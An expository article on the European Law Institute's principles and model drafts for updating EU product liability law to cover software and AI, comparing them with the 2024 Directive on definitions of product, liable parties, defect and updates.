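# The European Law Institute's Guiding Principles for Updating the Product Liability Directive for the Digital Age

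## The 1985 rules, the ten principles and their route to the lawmakers

The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Updating the Product Liability Directive for the Digital Age* (2021) are ten recommendations for updating the European Union's law on defective products for software and artificial intelligence. Christian Twigg-Flesner, a law professor at the University of Warwick, wrote them. He wanted to update Council Directive 85/374/EEC, the 1985 Directive, which settles who pays when a defective product injures someone or destroys their property. (A directive is an EU law that requires every member state to pass national rules to the same effect.) In October 2024 the EU replaced it with Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the 2024 Directive, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules, so courts will keep applying the 1985 Directive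 for years.

### How a claim works under the 1985 Directive

In most claims for compensation outside contract, the injured person has to show that the defendant was careless. This is hard to prove against a manufacturer, because any carelessness happened inside a factory the victim has never seen. The 1985 Directive removes this requirement. The claimant must prove damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between the two. If the claimant succeeds, the producer pays however careful it was, a rule lawyers call strict liability. In the preamble, the lawmakers reasoned that only liability without fault could fairly share out the risks of modern technological production. Hans-Claudius Taschner, the Commission official in charge of the drafting, had taken much of this thinking from American case law.

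A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. According to Koch, Borghetti and colleagues (2022), in *ELI Response to the Public Consultation on Civil Liability*, the victim must show that the product as a whole fell short of reasonable safety expectations and that this shortfall caused the loss. The victim need not show which part failed, or at what stage of design or manufacture the fault arose. Someone who cuts a finger on a sharp kitchen knife has no claim, because the knife caused damage but was not defective.

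"Producer" includes the maker of a finished product, component or raw material, and a business that puts its own brand on goods made by others. A firm that imports the product into the EU is liable in the same way. If nobody can identify a producer, the claimant can sue the supplier instead. Where several parties are liable, the claimant can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that defendant can then try to recover a share from the others.

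The 1985 Directive covers damage to property only if the property was for private use and the loss exceeds 500 euros, and it gives the producer a short list of defences. *New Product Liability Directive* (De Luca, 2023), a briefing for the European Parliament, gives the time limits as three years to bring a claim and an outer limit of ten. The Directive leaves victims free to claim in contract or for negligence as well. According to Koch and colleagues, victims in most member states largely ignored the Directive in its first decades because national law already gave them remedies that were as good or better.

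The 1985 rules worked well for products such as lawn mowers and defibrillators, but software caused several problems for them. Bernhard Koch, a professor of civil law at Innsbruck, described the main one in the European Law Institute's *Newsletter* (2021). The rules set the standard of safety a product has to meet at the time the producer puts it into circulation, and the producer is not liable for defects that arise later. This assumes that the producer loses control of the product at that point, but software producers often keep control because they continue to send updates. Software may also have no physical form, and an AI system can change its behaviour after sale as it learns.

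Connection to other products can also make a defect hard to prove. Koch's example is a smartphone that catches fire. The phone's maker is responsible if the cause was a faulty battery, badly designed pre-installed software or a bad update. But if another company's app overworked the processor until the phone overheated, it is much less clear that the phone was defective. The victim has to prove a defect without knowing which of these happened. Koch did not think this required replacing the rules, because courts had long dealt with products that somebody altered after sale. He thought the distribution of the burden of proof needed rethinking, though not necessarily a fundamental change.

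### The Institute and its ten principles

The European Law Institute (ELI) is an independent non-profit body in Vienna. Judges, practitioners and academics founded it in 2011 to research European law and offer drafts and advice to lawmakers. It has no official role in legislation. In 2020 it started a series of Innovation Papers, in which members could put forward ideas that deserved attention but did not yet rest on a full research project. The papers are usually no more than ten pages long, and ELI accepts that they may be tentative. Twigg-Flesner's paper was the first in the series. He prepared it in several stages with comments from the membership, and ELI's governing Council approved it on 21 January 2021 in *Council Decision CD 2021/1*.

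The ten principles, in the order in which the European Law Institute listed them that winter, come to this:

1. Keep a clear and simple way for people harmed by defective products to obtain compensation.
2. Balance the protection of individuals against innovation and the use of digital technology.
3. Align product liability with related areas of law, and with non-legal measures.
4. Widen "product" to cover goods with digital elements, digital content and certain digital services.
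5. Redraw the circle of liable parties to fit the businesses that now supply products.
6. Adapt the notion of defect to the features of digital products.
7. Review "damage", with a view to including damage to digital elements and data.
8. Reconsider the burden of proof where a claimant cannot tell which part of a digital system failed.
9. Revise the defences open to the producer.
10. Introduce a system of recourse that passes the final cost to whoever was responsible.

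Principles 4 to 9 rework the concepts of the 1985 Directive one at a time. The other four concern the purpose of the whole system and how it fits into its wider context.

In the first principle, Twigg-Flesner sought to preserve the core of the 1985 scheme. A year later, Koch and colleagues, including Twigg-Flesner, restated that an injured person must still be able to seek compensation from a range of parties, whatever else changes. They left open who those parties should be, and thought a 2002 judgment against France might need reconsidering. French law had let victims sue the retailer in every case. The Court of Justice held that the 1985 Directive did not allow this, and that member states could not be more generous to victims than the EU scheme, at least within its field.

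The second principle is about balancing victims' protection with innovation. Rules that favour victims too heavily may discourage firms from developing or using digital technology, but if the rules favour firms too heavily, consumers may lose trust in the technology and not buy it. Few people would dispute this, but it does not settle where the balance lies. Monique Goyens, then head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled in the European Law Institute's newsletter that opponents in the 1980s had predicted a flood of claims and sharply higher insurance premiums, neither of which happened. But Goyens was arguing for stronger consumer rights, and a law that victims seldom used would not have produced a flood of claims, so the experience she cites is only weak evidence of how a much broader regime would work.

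Koch and colleagues had other reasons for caution. They doubted that easier compensation is a good way to build public confidence in a new technology. People generally expect automation to reduce risk, and a special path to compensation might suggest that it increases risk. They also questioned why a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car should have an easier claim than one hit by an ordinary car. They did not rule out a justification, but said that a legislator who favours one group of victims owes the others an explanation. This supports general rules that also work for AI over special rules for AI, which is roughly what the first principle implied.

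The third principle is more technical and more consequential. Product liability is closely related to two other areas of EU law, and the three fit together badly. Suppose a defective washing machine leaks and ruins the floor. The owner can claim against the producer for the floor under the 1985 Directive, but has to claim against the shop for the machine itself under a separate directive on the sale of goods. The sales directive gives a right to remedies for the faulty machine but leaves damages to national law. Koch and colleagues would ideally have let buyers claim directly against the producer for faulty goods as well, an idea the Commission had rejected in 2007.

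The other related area of law is product safety law, which forbids producers to market unsafe products. It and the 1985 Directive defined "producer" separately, and nobody had coordinated "safe" with "defective", although one would expect a product that is unsafe under safety law to be defective under the Directive.

Twigg-Flesner's paper called for coordination, but how far that could go became clear only in 2022, when the European Law Institute published the *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2022), a complete model law with comments. The draft takes many definitions directly from existing safety and sales legislation. It also adds a chapter, without precedent in the 1985 Directive, that would make businesses liable for harm resulting from their breach of safety duties. In the draft's example, a producer recalls an electric scooter because of a fault in the speed control.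 A distributor who ignores the recall and keeps selling the scooter would be liable to a buyer injured in a speeding accident. If the battery caught fire instead, the distributor would not be liable under this chapter, because ignoring the recall had not specifically raised the risk of fire.

The tenth principle deals with recourse, the right of a defendant who has compensated the victim to recover the money from others who are liable. Since the victim may collect everything from one defendant, the one who pays is often not the one at fault. In an example from the ELI Draft, Companies A and B jointly market a bottle stopper that is supposed to keep air out, and Company C makes the vacuum part. The part fails and expensive wine turns to vinegar. The owner of the wine can recover the entire loss from A. Whether A can then recover the money from C depends on national law, because the 1985 Directive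 leaves recourse to the member states, and their rules differ widely. Twigg-Flesner noted that A's right against C may also expire under a national limitation period.

He therefore asked for a clear and consistent system of recourse in the new law. Where nobody can establish who was ultimately responsible, he suggested that the parties might have to share the cost in proportion. Koch and colleagues added that the system could work as a default, which businesses could replace by contract, perhaps under some control. The ELI Draft was less ambitious. It required an effective right of recourse, no less favourable than in comparable domestic cases, but left the legal basis to national law and let businesses exclude the right by contract among themselves. The Commission's proposal of September 2022 left recourse outside EU rules. In its *ELI Feedback on the EC Proposal for a Revised Product Liability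 Directive* (2023), ELI called this "highly unfortunate" and asked that the new law at least regulate disclosure of evidence, burden of proof and time limits between businesses. Otherwise a manufacturer might lose to a victim who relied on a presumption, and then have to prove the same facts against its supplier without one.

### From the Innovation Paper to the 2024 Directive

When the principles came out, the Commission had not decided whether to revise the 1985 Directive. Mark Beamish, an official in its department for the internal market and industry, said so at the European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on Guiding Principles for Updating the Product Liability Directive* (2021), which more than 130 people attended on 23 February 2021. He said that he personally could see a case for updating the Directive.

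In the autumn of 2021 the Commission opened a public consultation on liability rules for the digital age and AI. ELI had until 10 January 2022 to answer, and a group of seven under Koch wrote the ELI Response. One member, Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna, had meanwhile drafted a complete new directive, but the group had no time to discuss it before the deadline. They returned to it in the spring, still in a hurry, and the ELI Council approved the resulting Draft on 5 July 2022. The advisory committee included representatives of consumers, injury lawyers, the bar and insurers. The European Law Institute (2022) announced a public webinar on the Draft for 29 August.

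The Commission published its proposal on 28 September 2022, together with a second one for an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It formally withdrew the second proposal in 2025. ELI's group reconvened without Twigg-Flesner, and the ELI Council approved the group's comments on 1 December 2022. ELI released them on 9 December and issued a final version the following month. The 2024 Directive is dated 23 October 2024 and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 18 November. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into their national law, as Sproul and Gibson note in *How the UK's product liability rules compare to the EU's*.

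### How much influence did the Institute have?

ELI wrote in *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) that its work "has visibly inspired and informed" both the Commission's proposal and the final text. It said it had informally shared much of that work with EU institutions while still preparing it. ELI went further in *Product Liability Reform* (2026), its announcement of a webinar on British law that Twigg-Flesner was to chair, saying it had "prompted a debate" at EU level about the need for reform.

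These are the European Law Institute's statements about its own success, and they have become stronger over time. In December 2022 ELI said only that it was happy the Commission had heard the calls for reform, including its own. The informal sharing of drafts is the most valuable detail because it describes a way ELI could have had influence. ELI did not specify which drafts it shared, with whom, or when.

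ELI was certainly in contact with officials. Beamish returned for the 2022 webinar on the ELI Response, this time with Dirk Staudenmayer of the Commission's justice department. The project page for the European Law Institute's *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* describes their feedback as "very positive", though this is ELI's summary of what guests said at its own event. The feedback shows that people working on the file in two departments knew ELI's arguments months before the proposal appeared, but not that they changed their text in response.

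The dates make ELI's influence on the Commission more plausible for some documents than for others. The Guiding Principles preceded the Commission's decision to act, and the ELI Response arrived during the consultation. The ELI Draft, however, was approved only twelve weeks before the Commission published its proposal. By July, the proposal was probably no longer open to much rewriting, because it needed an impact assessment and the agreement of several departments. ELI's drafters knew of the Commission's plans when they wrote the Draft, and they called it "very tentative in nature" and a toolbox. Any similarity between the Draft and the proposal could come from informal exchanges in the spring, or from both sets of drafters working with the same materials.

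The main difficulty for any strong claim about ELI's influence is that many other materials came first. The Commission evaluated the 1985 Directive in 2018, and its Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies reported in 2019. BEUC followed in May 2020, and on 20 October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to adapt the liability rules to digital technology. ELI's Guiding Principles appeared in January 2021, so they cannot have started the debate. Koch and colleagues cited the Expert Group and the Parliament when they wrote that the need for reform was well documented.

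The earlier documents also contained much of the substance. BEUC's *Product Liability 2.0* (2020) argued that the 1985 framework no longer suited digital goods. According to Goyens, BEUC wanted digital content and services to count as products, liability to continue after the product reaches the market, and online marketplaces to be liable sometimes. Much of this resembles principles 4 to 9. BEUC went further in places. For instance, it wanted compensation for purely financial loss, which ELI advised leaving to national law. The 2024 Directive is closer to ELI on this point because it does not cover such loss, but the 1985 Directive did not cover it either, so the legislator only had to keep the existing position.

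ELI borrowed openly from the Expert Group. The eighth principle relies on the group's idea of a "commercial and technological unit", a set of linked products and software that their makers have coordinated. A victim need only prove that the unit as a whole is defective. ELI and the Expert Group also had people in common. Koch sat on the Expert Group, then led the ELI Response and was one of two reporters for the ELI Draft. An idea that appears in both the Expert Group's report and ELI's papers may have reached the Commission first through the Expert Group, which was advising it.

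In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022), the European Commission credits further analysis of the old rules' shortcomings for digital technology to its White Paper on AI, the report that accompanied it, and the Expert Group.

The European legislator did not adopt all of ELI's more unusual proposals. A large part of the ELI Draft was a chapter on breach of safety duties, which its drafters had hoped would link product liability to safety law across the EU. ELI acknowledges that the legislator did not take up this chapter.

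## Whether software is a product, and who is liable for it

The 1985 Directive applies to "movables" and to electricity. While companies sold programs on disks, it hardly mattered whether a program was a movable, because the disk was one. Once they began to sell downloads, the answer depended on each country's property law. Bernhard Koch compared Germany and Austria in the European Law Institute's newsletter. Under the German Civil Code, every "thing" is a physical object, so a downloaded program cannot be a movable. The Austrian Civil Code defines a thing much more broadly, so a program could have qualified. But when Austria wrote the Directive into national law, its legislator added the word "corporeal" to the definition of a product, which excluded downloaded programs there too.

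In 1988 the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the Directive covered software. Koch thought this answer of little use today, because software came on physical media at the time. In his view, it did confirm that the Directive covers physical goods with software inside them. It left open whether the embedded software is legally a component, which determines whether a victim can sue its developer, and whether software distributed on its own is a product. Koch wanted the text of the law, not a guidance document, to settle both questions, whichever way they were decided.

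### ELI's "digital product"

Twigg-Flesner called for a wider definition of "product" in the fourth principle, and the ELI Response set out what it should cover. There, Koch and colleagues took the test for goods with digital elements from EU sales law. An item meets the test if it could not perform its functions without the digital part, as with a smartwatch that works only with a phone app. If a flaw in the app causes harm, they wanted the victim to be able to sue the watchmaker, even if another company wrote the app. The watchmaker could then recover the money from the developer, with whom it usually has a contract.

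Koch and colleagues argued for covering standalone software mainly for consistency. Apps can also cause injury and damage property, and it would be odd if a program counted as a component when it came with a device but wasn't covered when the owner downloaded it. They applied the same reasoning to software as a service, which runs on the provider's servers. They reasoned that the provider does much the same job as a developer who sells a program and keeps updating it, and that users probably expect the same safety from both. They were less sure about other digital content. They thought the law could cover only "functional" content, meaning software and apps, and advised against covering raw data such as satellite navigation maps.

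Six months later, the ELI Draft went further and defined a product as any tangible movable item, with or without a digital element, or any digital product. "Digital product" meant digital content and digital services, two terms from Directive (EU) 2019/770 on consumer contracts. Digital content is data supplied in digital form, and digital services let users create, process, store or share such data. A phone's operating system would be a digital element of the phone, while a banking app that the owner installs would be a product in its own right. The European Law Institute's drafters also discussed whether to name AI, but decided that this would add nothing because digital content already included it.

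The Draft excluded all other services, even if the provider delivered the result digitally. A lawyer who sends a client a memo as a digital file, for example, would not be a producer. An attempt in the early 1990s at an EU directive on liability for services had failed, and the drafters did not think product liability was the place to try again.

Borrowing the two terms was useful because any Court of Justice ruling on their meaning in the consumer contracts directive would also settle their meaning in the product liability rules. The drawback was that "data supplied in digital form", taken literally, includes an e-book, and the Draft's definition had no exception for mere information.

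### Objections to covering software

Some people doubted that strict liability for traditional products could simply be extended to software. At a European Law Institute (ELI) webinar in February 2021, Piotr Machnikowski, a law professor in Wrocław, discussed whether digital products are similar enough to traditional ones. A paper he later wrote with Koch and others for the ELI offers some support for these doubts. It explains strict liability by the gap between a product's release and its use, which typically lets the maker rule out defects beforehand. With software this gap can disappear, especially if the program runs on the provider's servers. The paper also concedes that defects are exceptional in traditional products, whereas software errors are constant and largely unavoidable.

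But a provider that keeps control of its software has more power to prevent harm than a toaster maker, because it can repair the software after release. And an error leads to liability only if it is a defect in the legal sense. The ELI Feedback (European Law Institute, 2023) adds that it makes no difference to a victim whether someone bought the program outright or subscribed to it. These replies are more convincing for a company that runs its own service than for a small developer whose code ends up in other firms' products.

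CCIA Europe (2023), a lobby group for technology companies, argued during the final negotiations that the new law should not encourage litigation, because this would hold back innovation. It also objected to describing the inclusion of software as a clarification, because it considered the inclusion new. That objection was largely right. The law's preamble uses the word "clarified", but the European Parliament's summary describes the law as extending the definition of a product. *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (Wagner, 2024) also treats it as an extension. Strict liability is certainly new for programs downloaded in Germany or Austria.

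The warning about innovation is harder to assess because there is no experience with the new rules yet. The legislator expected the opposite, that clearer rules would encourage people to take up new technology.

The legislator made one concession to small software firms. When a manufacturer builds a small firm's code into a product, the two may agree that the manufacturer will not seek recourse from the firm. Victims lose little by this, because both the manufacturer and the firm remain liable to them.

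### What the 2024 Directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) keeps the word "movables" and adds a list of electricity, raw materials, digital manufacturing files and software. (A digital manufacturing file is a template that controls a machine, such as a design for a 3D printer.) The directive does not define software, and according to the European Law Institute (ELI), the drafters left the definition out on purpose. The preamble gives operating systems, firmware, computer programs, applications and AI systems as examples. It makes no difference whether the program is stored on a device, accessed through the cloud or supplied by subscription. ELI had asked in its Feedback for an express mention of software as a service, and the final text has one in the preamble, though not in the definition of a product.

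Mere information is not a product. This excludes the contents of media files and e-books, and the bare source code of a program.

Free and open-source software is outside the law too, as long as nobody develops or supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A developer loses this protection by charging for the software, or by taking users' personal data in exchange and using it for anything beyond the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a manufacturer builds a volunteer's free code into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the volunteer, is liable for faults in the code.

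Services are also excluded, except for what the Directive calls a related service. This is a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions, such as the voice assistant that controls a device or the service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge. It counts as a component of the product if the manufacturer controls it, either by supplying it or by consenting to someone else supplying it. Recommending certain brands is not enough. Internet access never counts as a related service, although a product that becomes dangerous when the connection drops may itself be defective. Another example of a related service in the Directive is a continuous feed of traffic data to a navigation system. This goes further than the ELI Response, which argued for excluding map data.

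The ELI Draft treated both digital content and digital services as products, so a court would not have had to decide which of them a chatbot was. A social network, whose users share data, would also have been a product. The 2024 Directive instead uses the term "software", which leaves a difficult line to draw. Software as a service is a product, but a service that a company provides with the help of software is not. A company that runs a program on its own servers for its customers might be providing either.

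### Who uses the software?

The European Law Institute (ELI) took up this problem in a June 2026 supplement to its Draft, prompted by a wave of lawsuits in the United States. A Los Angeles jury had found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a user through defective or negligent design and failure to warn. In another case, parents claim that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide. ELI expected similar claims in Europe and examined whether the 2024 Directive could support them. It called its answers tentative because only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

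ELI starts from the difference between buying a car and taking a taxi. A buyer uses the car, so the dealer has supplied a product. A taxi company uses the car itself, and the passenger receives a service. In the same way, software is a product if the provider releases it for others to use. If the provider uses it to do something for a customer, as a tax adviser uses a calculator, the customer receives a service. ELI proposes four questions to identify the user:

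1. Who decides to use this software and not some other means? A person who asks a chatbot for a nearby restaurant has chosen the chatbot. A person who consults a restaurant guide has not, even if the guide runs a chatbot in the background.
2. Who determines when, how often and in what circumstances the software runs?
3. Who enters the prompts, commands or data? A bank that can feed customers' data into a credit-scoring system at any hour is using the system. If it has to send the data to another company during office hours and wait for a score, the other company is the user.
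4. Who mainly checks the output? Drivers judge for themselves whether a navigation app's route makes sense, but at a railway's service desk it is the clerk's job to get the train times right.

ELI does not rank these questions or explain what happens if they point in different directions.

In its robotaxi example, a manufacturer sells a self-driving car to a fleet operator, and the car crashes, injuring a passenger and a bystander. The operator is the user because it chose the car and runs it. Both victims can claim against the manufacturer, for whom the car is a product. The operator only provides transport, which is a service, so the victims would need another legal basis, such as negligence, to sue it. The law treats an ordinary taxi with a manufacturing fault the same way, which supports the test.

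The companion chatbot is a harder case than ELI makes it. A lonely person uses the chatbot for company and advice. It strongly suggests suicide as a solution, and the person attempts it and is severely injured. ELI considers the chatbot clearly a product. In support of that view, the person chose it, decided when to talk to it and typed the prompts. But someone in despair is poorly placed to check its advice, and the provider can alter the system at any time. ELI's conclusion still holds because of the preamble. Providers of software as a service always keep this kind of control, and the legislator included their software anyway, so continuing control cannot by itself turn a product into a service.

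### When the offering is a service

ELI sees three routes to liability for a digital offering. The most direct is to treat the offering itself as software. The other two are for cases where a court regards it as a service.

One argument relies on *Veedfald*, a 2001 judgment. A Danish hospital had made a defective fluid for use on a donor kidney, and another hospital run by the same authority used it to treat a patient. The fluid was never sold, but the Court of Justice held that the authority had put it into circulation, so product liability applied even though the patient was receiving a medical service. The 2024 Directive expressly covers those who make a product for their own use. ELI reasons that a social media company could therefore be liable as the manufacturer of its own content-moderation software. A robotaxi operator that built its own cars would be in the same position.

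This route does not help against a company that uses someone else's software. In a 2011 case, the Court did not apply product liability to a hospital that used a defective heated mattress in surgery, because another company had made the mattress. ELI also warns that the Court might refuse to extend *Veedfald* to software that is closely interwoven with a service. Separating a social network from the algorithm that arranges its posts is much harder than separating a bottle of fluid from an operation.

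The remaining way to treat a social network as part of a product is through its app. An app that people need to reach the network is plainly software, and the network might then be a related service, and so a component of the app. ELI itself wonders whether this is too far-fetched, and it probably is, because the harm would come from the network and the app would be little more than a way to reach it.

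ELI's examples about a skin remedy show that liability can depend on what the software did. In each, a social media user with a skin disease finds a recipe for a horseradish poultice that gives the application time as eight hours instead of eight minutes. The user follows it and suffers serious skin irritation. The platform has developed its own AI system to choose which posts users see.

If a person made the typing error and the system merely displayed the post, ELI would not hold the platform liable. It relies on the *Krone* judgment of 2021, in which the Court refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. If the AI system wrote the recipe itself from various sources, ELI would hold the platform liable as the manufacturer of a defective system. It would do the same if people had posted the recipe many times with the correct duration, but the system showed only the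 wrong version because its training had led it to prefer the longest treatment.

Generated text is the clearest of these cases, although a court would still have to accept that a system's output is more than information, which the Directive excludes. The distinction between displaying and selecting is harder to draw, because a platform's system selects every post it displays. Liability then depends on whether the selection went wrong, though the user sees the same recipe either way. It may also depend on the uncertain extension of *Veedfald*. ELI's distinction does have the advantage of fitting the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which protects platforms that merely host other people's content.

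### Which businesses the victim can sue

In line with Twigg-Flesner's fifth principle, the ELI Draft and the 2024 Directive both revise the list of liable parties. Under each, the victim turns to businesses further down the list only if there is nobody suitable higher up. The listed parties include authorised representatives, who are persons in the EU appointed by foreign manufacturers to handle certain legal duties, and fulfilment service providers, which store, pack, address or dispatch goods that they do not own.

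| Party | ELI Draft | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the finished product | Liable | Liable |
| Maker of a defective component, including software | Liable if the component made the product defective | Liable if the component made the product defective |
| Importer and authorised representative | Liable if the maker is outside the EU | Liable if the maker is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment service provider | No place in the order | Liable if there is also no importer or authorised representative in the EU |
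| Online marketplace | Liable if there is no importer or authorised representative, and it appears to be behind the sale | Liable on the same terms as a distributor, if it appears to be behind the sale |
| Distributor | Liable if it does not name its supplier or a party higher up within a reasonable time | Liable if it does not promptly name a responsible business in the EU |

The main gain for software is that developers are now clearly among the parties who can be liable. Koch and colleagues had wanted the law to confirm that victims can sue the developer of embedded software directly. The 2024 Directive does this by treating software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers. The provider of a related service can also be liable.

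Marketplaces caused more disagreement. Monique Goyens of BEUC, writing in the European Law Institute's newsletter, wanted every business in the supply chain to be jointly liable. To support including marketplaces, she cited a study in which consumer groups found that 66% of 250 products sold online were unsafe, though this figure covers only the products they investigated. The ELI Response cited ELI's model rules, under which a platform with predominant influence over its sellers can be liable. It suggested adapting this idea at least for platforms through which people import goods from outside the EU.

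The Draft proposed a narrower rule, under which a platform is liable only if it presents the product, or otherwise enables the sale, in a way that leads consumers to believe that the supplier is the platform itself or a trader under its control. This condition comes from the proposed Digital Services Act, and the 2024 Directive has essentially the same one. A platform with great power over its sellers can therefore avoid liability under either text by making it clear that they are independent.

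The two texts differ more over who is liable first. For example, a seller outside the EU might offer a phone charger on a platform that appears to be the supplier, while a separate firm stores and ships it from a warehouse in Poland. If the charger starts a fire and there is no importer or authorised representative, the 2024 Directive lets the victim sue the warehouse firm, and the platform can avoid liability by promptly naming that firm. The Commission had already proposed to make fulfilment providers, such as this warehouse firm, liable ahead of platforms, and the European Law Institute (ELI) objected. It wanted platforms to come first and to be liable like importers, because they have to keep track of their traders, can arrange in advance how to recover money from them, and win the trust that leads people to buy. A warehouse firm may not even know what it is handling. ELI would have made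 such firms liable only if they had a lasting relationship with the manufacturer.

The European Parliament and Council kept the Commission's order, reasoning that fulfilment providers do many of the same things as importers. ELI has the better argument where the fulfilment provider handles only one customer order. But if the seller ships the charger directly from abroad, the platform will often have nobody in the EU to name and would then be liable under both texts.

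ELI also objected to the treatment of used goods. Its Draft made a business that fully refurbishes and resells a product liable as a producer, because buyers trust such a business to have checked the product's safety. The 2024 Directive instead applies to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market. In its Feedback on the Commission's similar proposal, ELI pointed out that modifying a product, for example by tuning a car, is different from restoring it to its original condition. The final preamble mentions refurbishment, but the test is still whether the product's function, compliance with safety rules or risks have changed. A firm that merely restores old phones to their original state and resells them may therefore be liable only as a distributor.

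## When software is defective, and what defences its maker has

Once a program counts as a product, its maker is still liable only for harm caused by a defect. The basic test of a defect has hardly changed since the Council of the European Communities adopted *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985). The test is objective because it depends on the safety that the public is *entitled* to expect, not on how safe the victim believed the product to be. In the comments on its Draft, the European Law Institute (ELI) reasoned that personal expectations can be one-sided or unrealistic, and that liability based on them could become so heavy that some products would disappear from the market.

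Carelessness alone doesn't make software defective, so even a careless developer owes nothing under these rules if the program turns out to be safe enough. Poor quality alone doesn't make it defective either. A translation app that produces clumsy sentences, for example, doesn't usually endanger anyone. The 1985 lawmakers expressly rejected fitness for use as the measure of a defect. In its 2026 Supplement, the European Law Institute explained that counting a lack of usefulness as a defect would open the way to claims for purely financial loss.

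Article 7 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the 2024 Directive, makes one exception. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take into account any failure to do so. A smoke alarm that fails to sound during a fire may therefore be defective, even though it did not start the fire.

### What the public may expect of digital products

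The 1985 Directive listed three circumstances for courts to consider: the presentation of the product, its reasonably expected use, and the time when the producer put it into circulation. In Guiding Principle 6, Twigg-Flesner asked lawmakers to adapt the concept of defect to digital products.

Article 7 of the ELI Draft kept the expectation test and added to it. Under one addition, a product was defective if it was less safe than it was designed to be, even if nobody had shown what the public could expect. This covers the rare toaster that leaves the factory with a loose wire. Software rarely has faults of that kind, because copies of a program are normally identical. But if "design" includes the developer's specification, the rule could have covered any coding error that made a program less safe than planned.

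The 2024 Directive has no such rule. This makes little difference to the owner of the toaster, because the public can obviously expect a toaster without loose wires. It may put the victim of a coding error at more of a disadvantage, since a court must still decide whether the public was entitled to expect a program without that error.

The 2024 Directive is at least as strict as the Draft on safety law. Under the Draft, courts were to consider legal safety standards in particular. ELI's comments added that breaching those standards makes a product defective, but compliance does not prove it safe, because the standards may be outdated or incomplete. The Directive includes the point about breaches in its definition of a defective product, which is now one that lacks the safety that the public may expect *or* the safety that the law requires.

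Most of the Draft's other factors have a counterpart in the 2024 Directive, often a narrower one. The Draft covered foreseeable misuse. Article 7 of the Directive mentions only foreseeable use, although the preamble extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable. For connected products, the Draft covered both a product's effect on other products and their effect on it, while the Directive lists only their effect on it. If a smart-home hub makes a heater overheat, a court deciding whether the hub is defective can still consider this unlisted effect, because it must take all circumstances into account.

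The Draft also required courts to consider everyone at risk from a product, especially children, older people and people with disabilities. The Directive refers to the needs of the group for whom the product is intended. This difference could matter for a chatbot that a company offers to adults but that many teenagers use. The Draft would have expressly made the teenagers' vulnerability relevant, whereas under the Directive their lawyers would have to argue that the provider also intended the chatbot for them, or rely on the general test.

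One factor in the Draft's test for defects was whether a product had appropriate protection against outside interference, including attacks by malicious third parties. The Directive instead refers to "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". If an attacker exploits a weakness that no such requirement addresses, the victim must rely on the general test of expected safety. ELI cautiously reads the final text to mean that vulnerability to attack may be a defect, at least if the maker failed to meet cybersecurity requirements.

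Both texts treat a product's ability to learn as a factor in deciding whether it is defective. A robot lawnmower, for example, might learn from experience to work faster by passing closer to people. Its maker might argue that the mower was safe when sold and became dangerous only later. ELI answered that a product is defective from the start if its design allows it to acquire dangerous properties. ELI interprets the 2024 Directive in a similar way.

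The Draft had left out the 1985 rule that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The lawmakers also kept this rule in the 2024 Directive and extended it to updates. Koch and colleagues had doubted that it could still work for products that constantly receive improvements. The rule is still worth keeping because, without it, a developer that released a safer version might seem to admit that the previous version was defective.

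### Is every wrong answer a defect?

The 2026 Supplement gives the example of an app that analyses photographs of skin and advises users whether to see a doctor about melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A woman uploads a picture and the app tells her not to worry, but she has skin cancer. ELI has no doubt that the app is a product, but it leaves national courts to decide whether it is defective.

The developer could object that the app did not give her cancer and merely failed to be useful. This objection is weak because a court could treat the app, like the smoke alarm, as a product meant to prevent harm, in this case the harm from late treatment. The app may also have created a danger, because false reassurance can keep someone from seeing a doctor.

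It is harder to say whether one wrong answer makes the app defective. According to the European Law Institute, damage does not by itself prove a defect, because the public is not entitled to absolute safety. Suppose the app misses five melanomas in every hundred, and dermatologists who look at the same photographs miss ten. The app is safe enough compared with the doctors, even though it failed this user. If a rival app misses only two, the user still can't win on that ground alone, because the existence of a better product does not prove a defect. But if the app mostly misses melanomas on dark skin, a court could well find that users with dark skin were entitled to better results, or at least to an app that declined to answer. The Directive does not specify which of these comparisons to make.

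A court might also want to weigh the cancers the app finds in people who would never have seen a doctor against those it misses. ELI notes that lawyers disagree on whether such weighing is helpful or even permitted, and will continue to disagree until the Court of Justice decides. Koch and colleagues had taken no position on replacing the expectation test with a risk-utility test.

There is a strong argument for weighing risks against benefits with software of this kind. An app that sent every user to a doctor would miss nothing but be useless, so any realistic expectation has to allow for some errors. The argument against weighing is that asking whether more safety was worth the cost comes close to asking whether the developer acted reasonably, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary. Weighing could also require experts to compare the program with a hypothetical better one.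 ELI sees it as an advantage of the present definition that courts can judge software by its behaviour without examining the code. Courts will probably do some weighing anyway when they decide what error rate the public must accept.

A disclaimer would not settle the case, because under the preamble to the 2024 Directive, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. How the app is presented still counts, so a developer that advertises it as a substitute for a dermatologist raises expectations more than one that offers it as a first check.

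### Updates and the moment of sale

In the European Law Institute's newsletter, Koch called the moment when the producer puts a product into circulation the "magic moment" of the 1985 Directive. That moment sets the standard of safety, and the producer is not liable for defects that arise after it. The ten-year limit on liability also starts then, and the producer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect at that time.

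A smart heating controller might work safely for three years until an update from its maker causes the boiler to overheat. Under the 1985 rules, the maker could argue that the defect arose after the product was put into circulation. Koch and colleagues wanted to allow this defence only if the defect was absent both at the original release and at the latest update by the maker or an affiliated company. Koch himself had suggested looking at when the maker last influenced the product, and presuming that the defect came from its original state or from an update.

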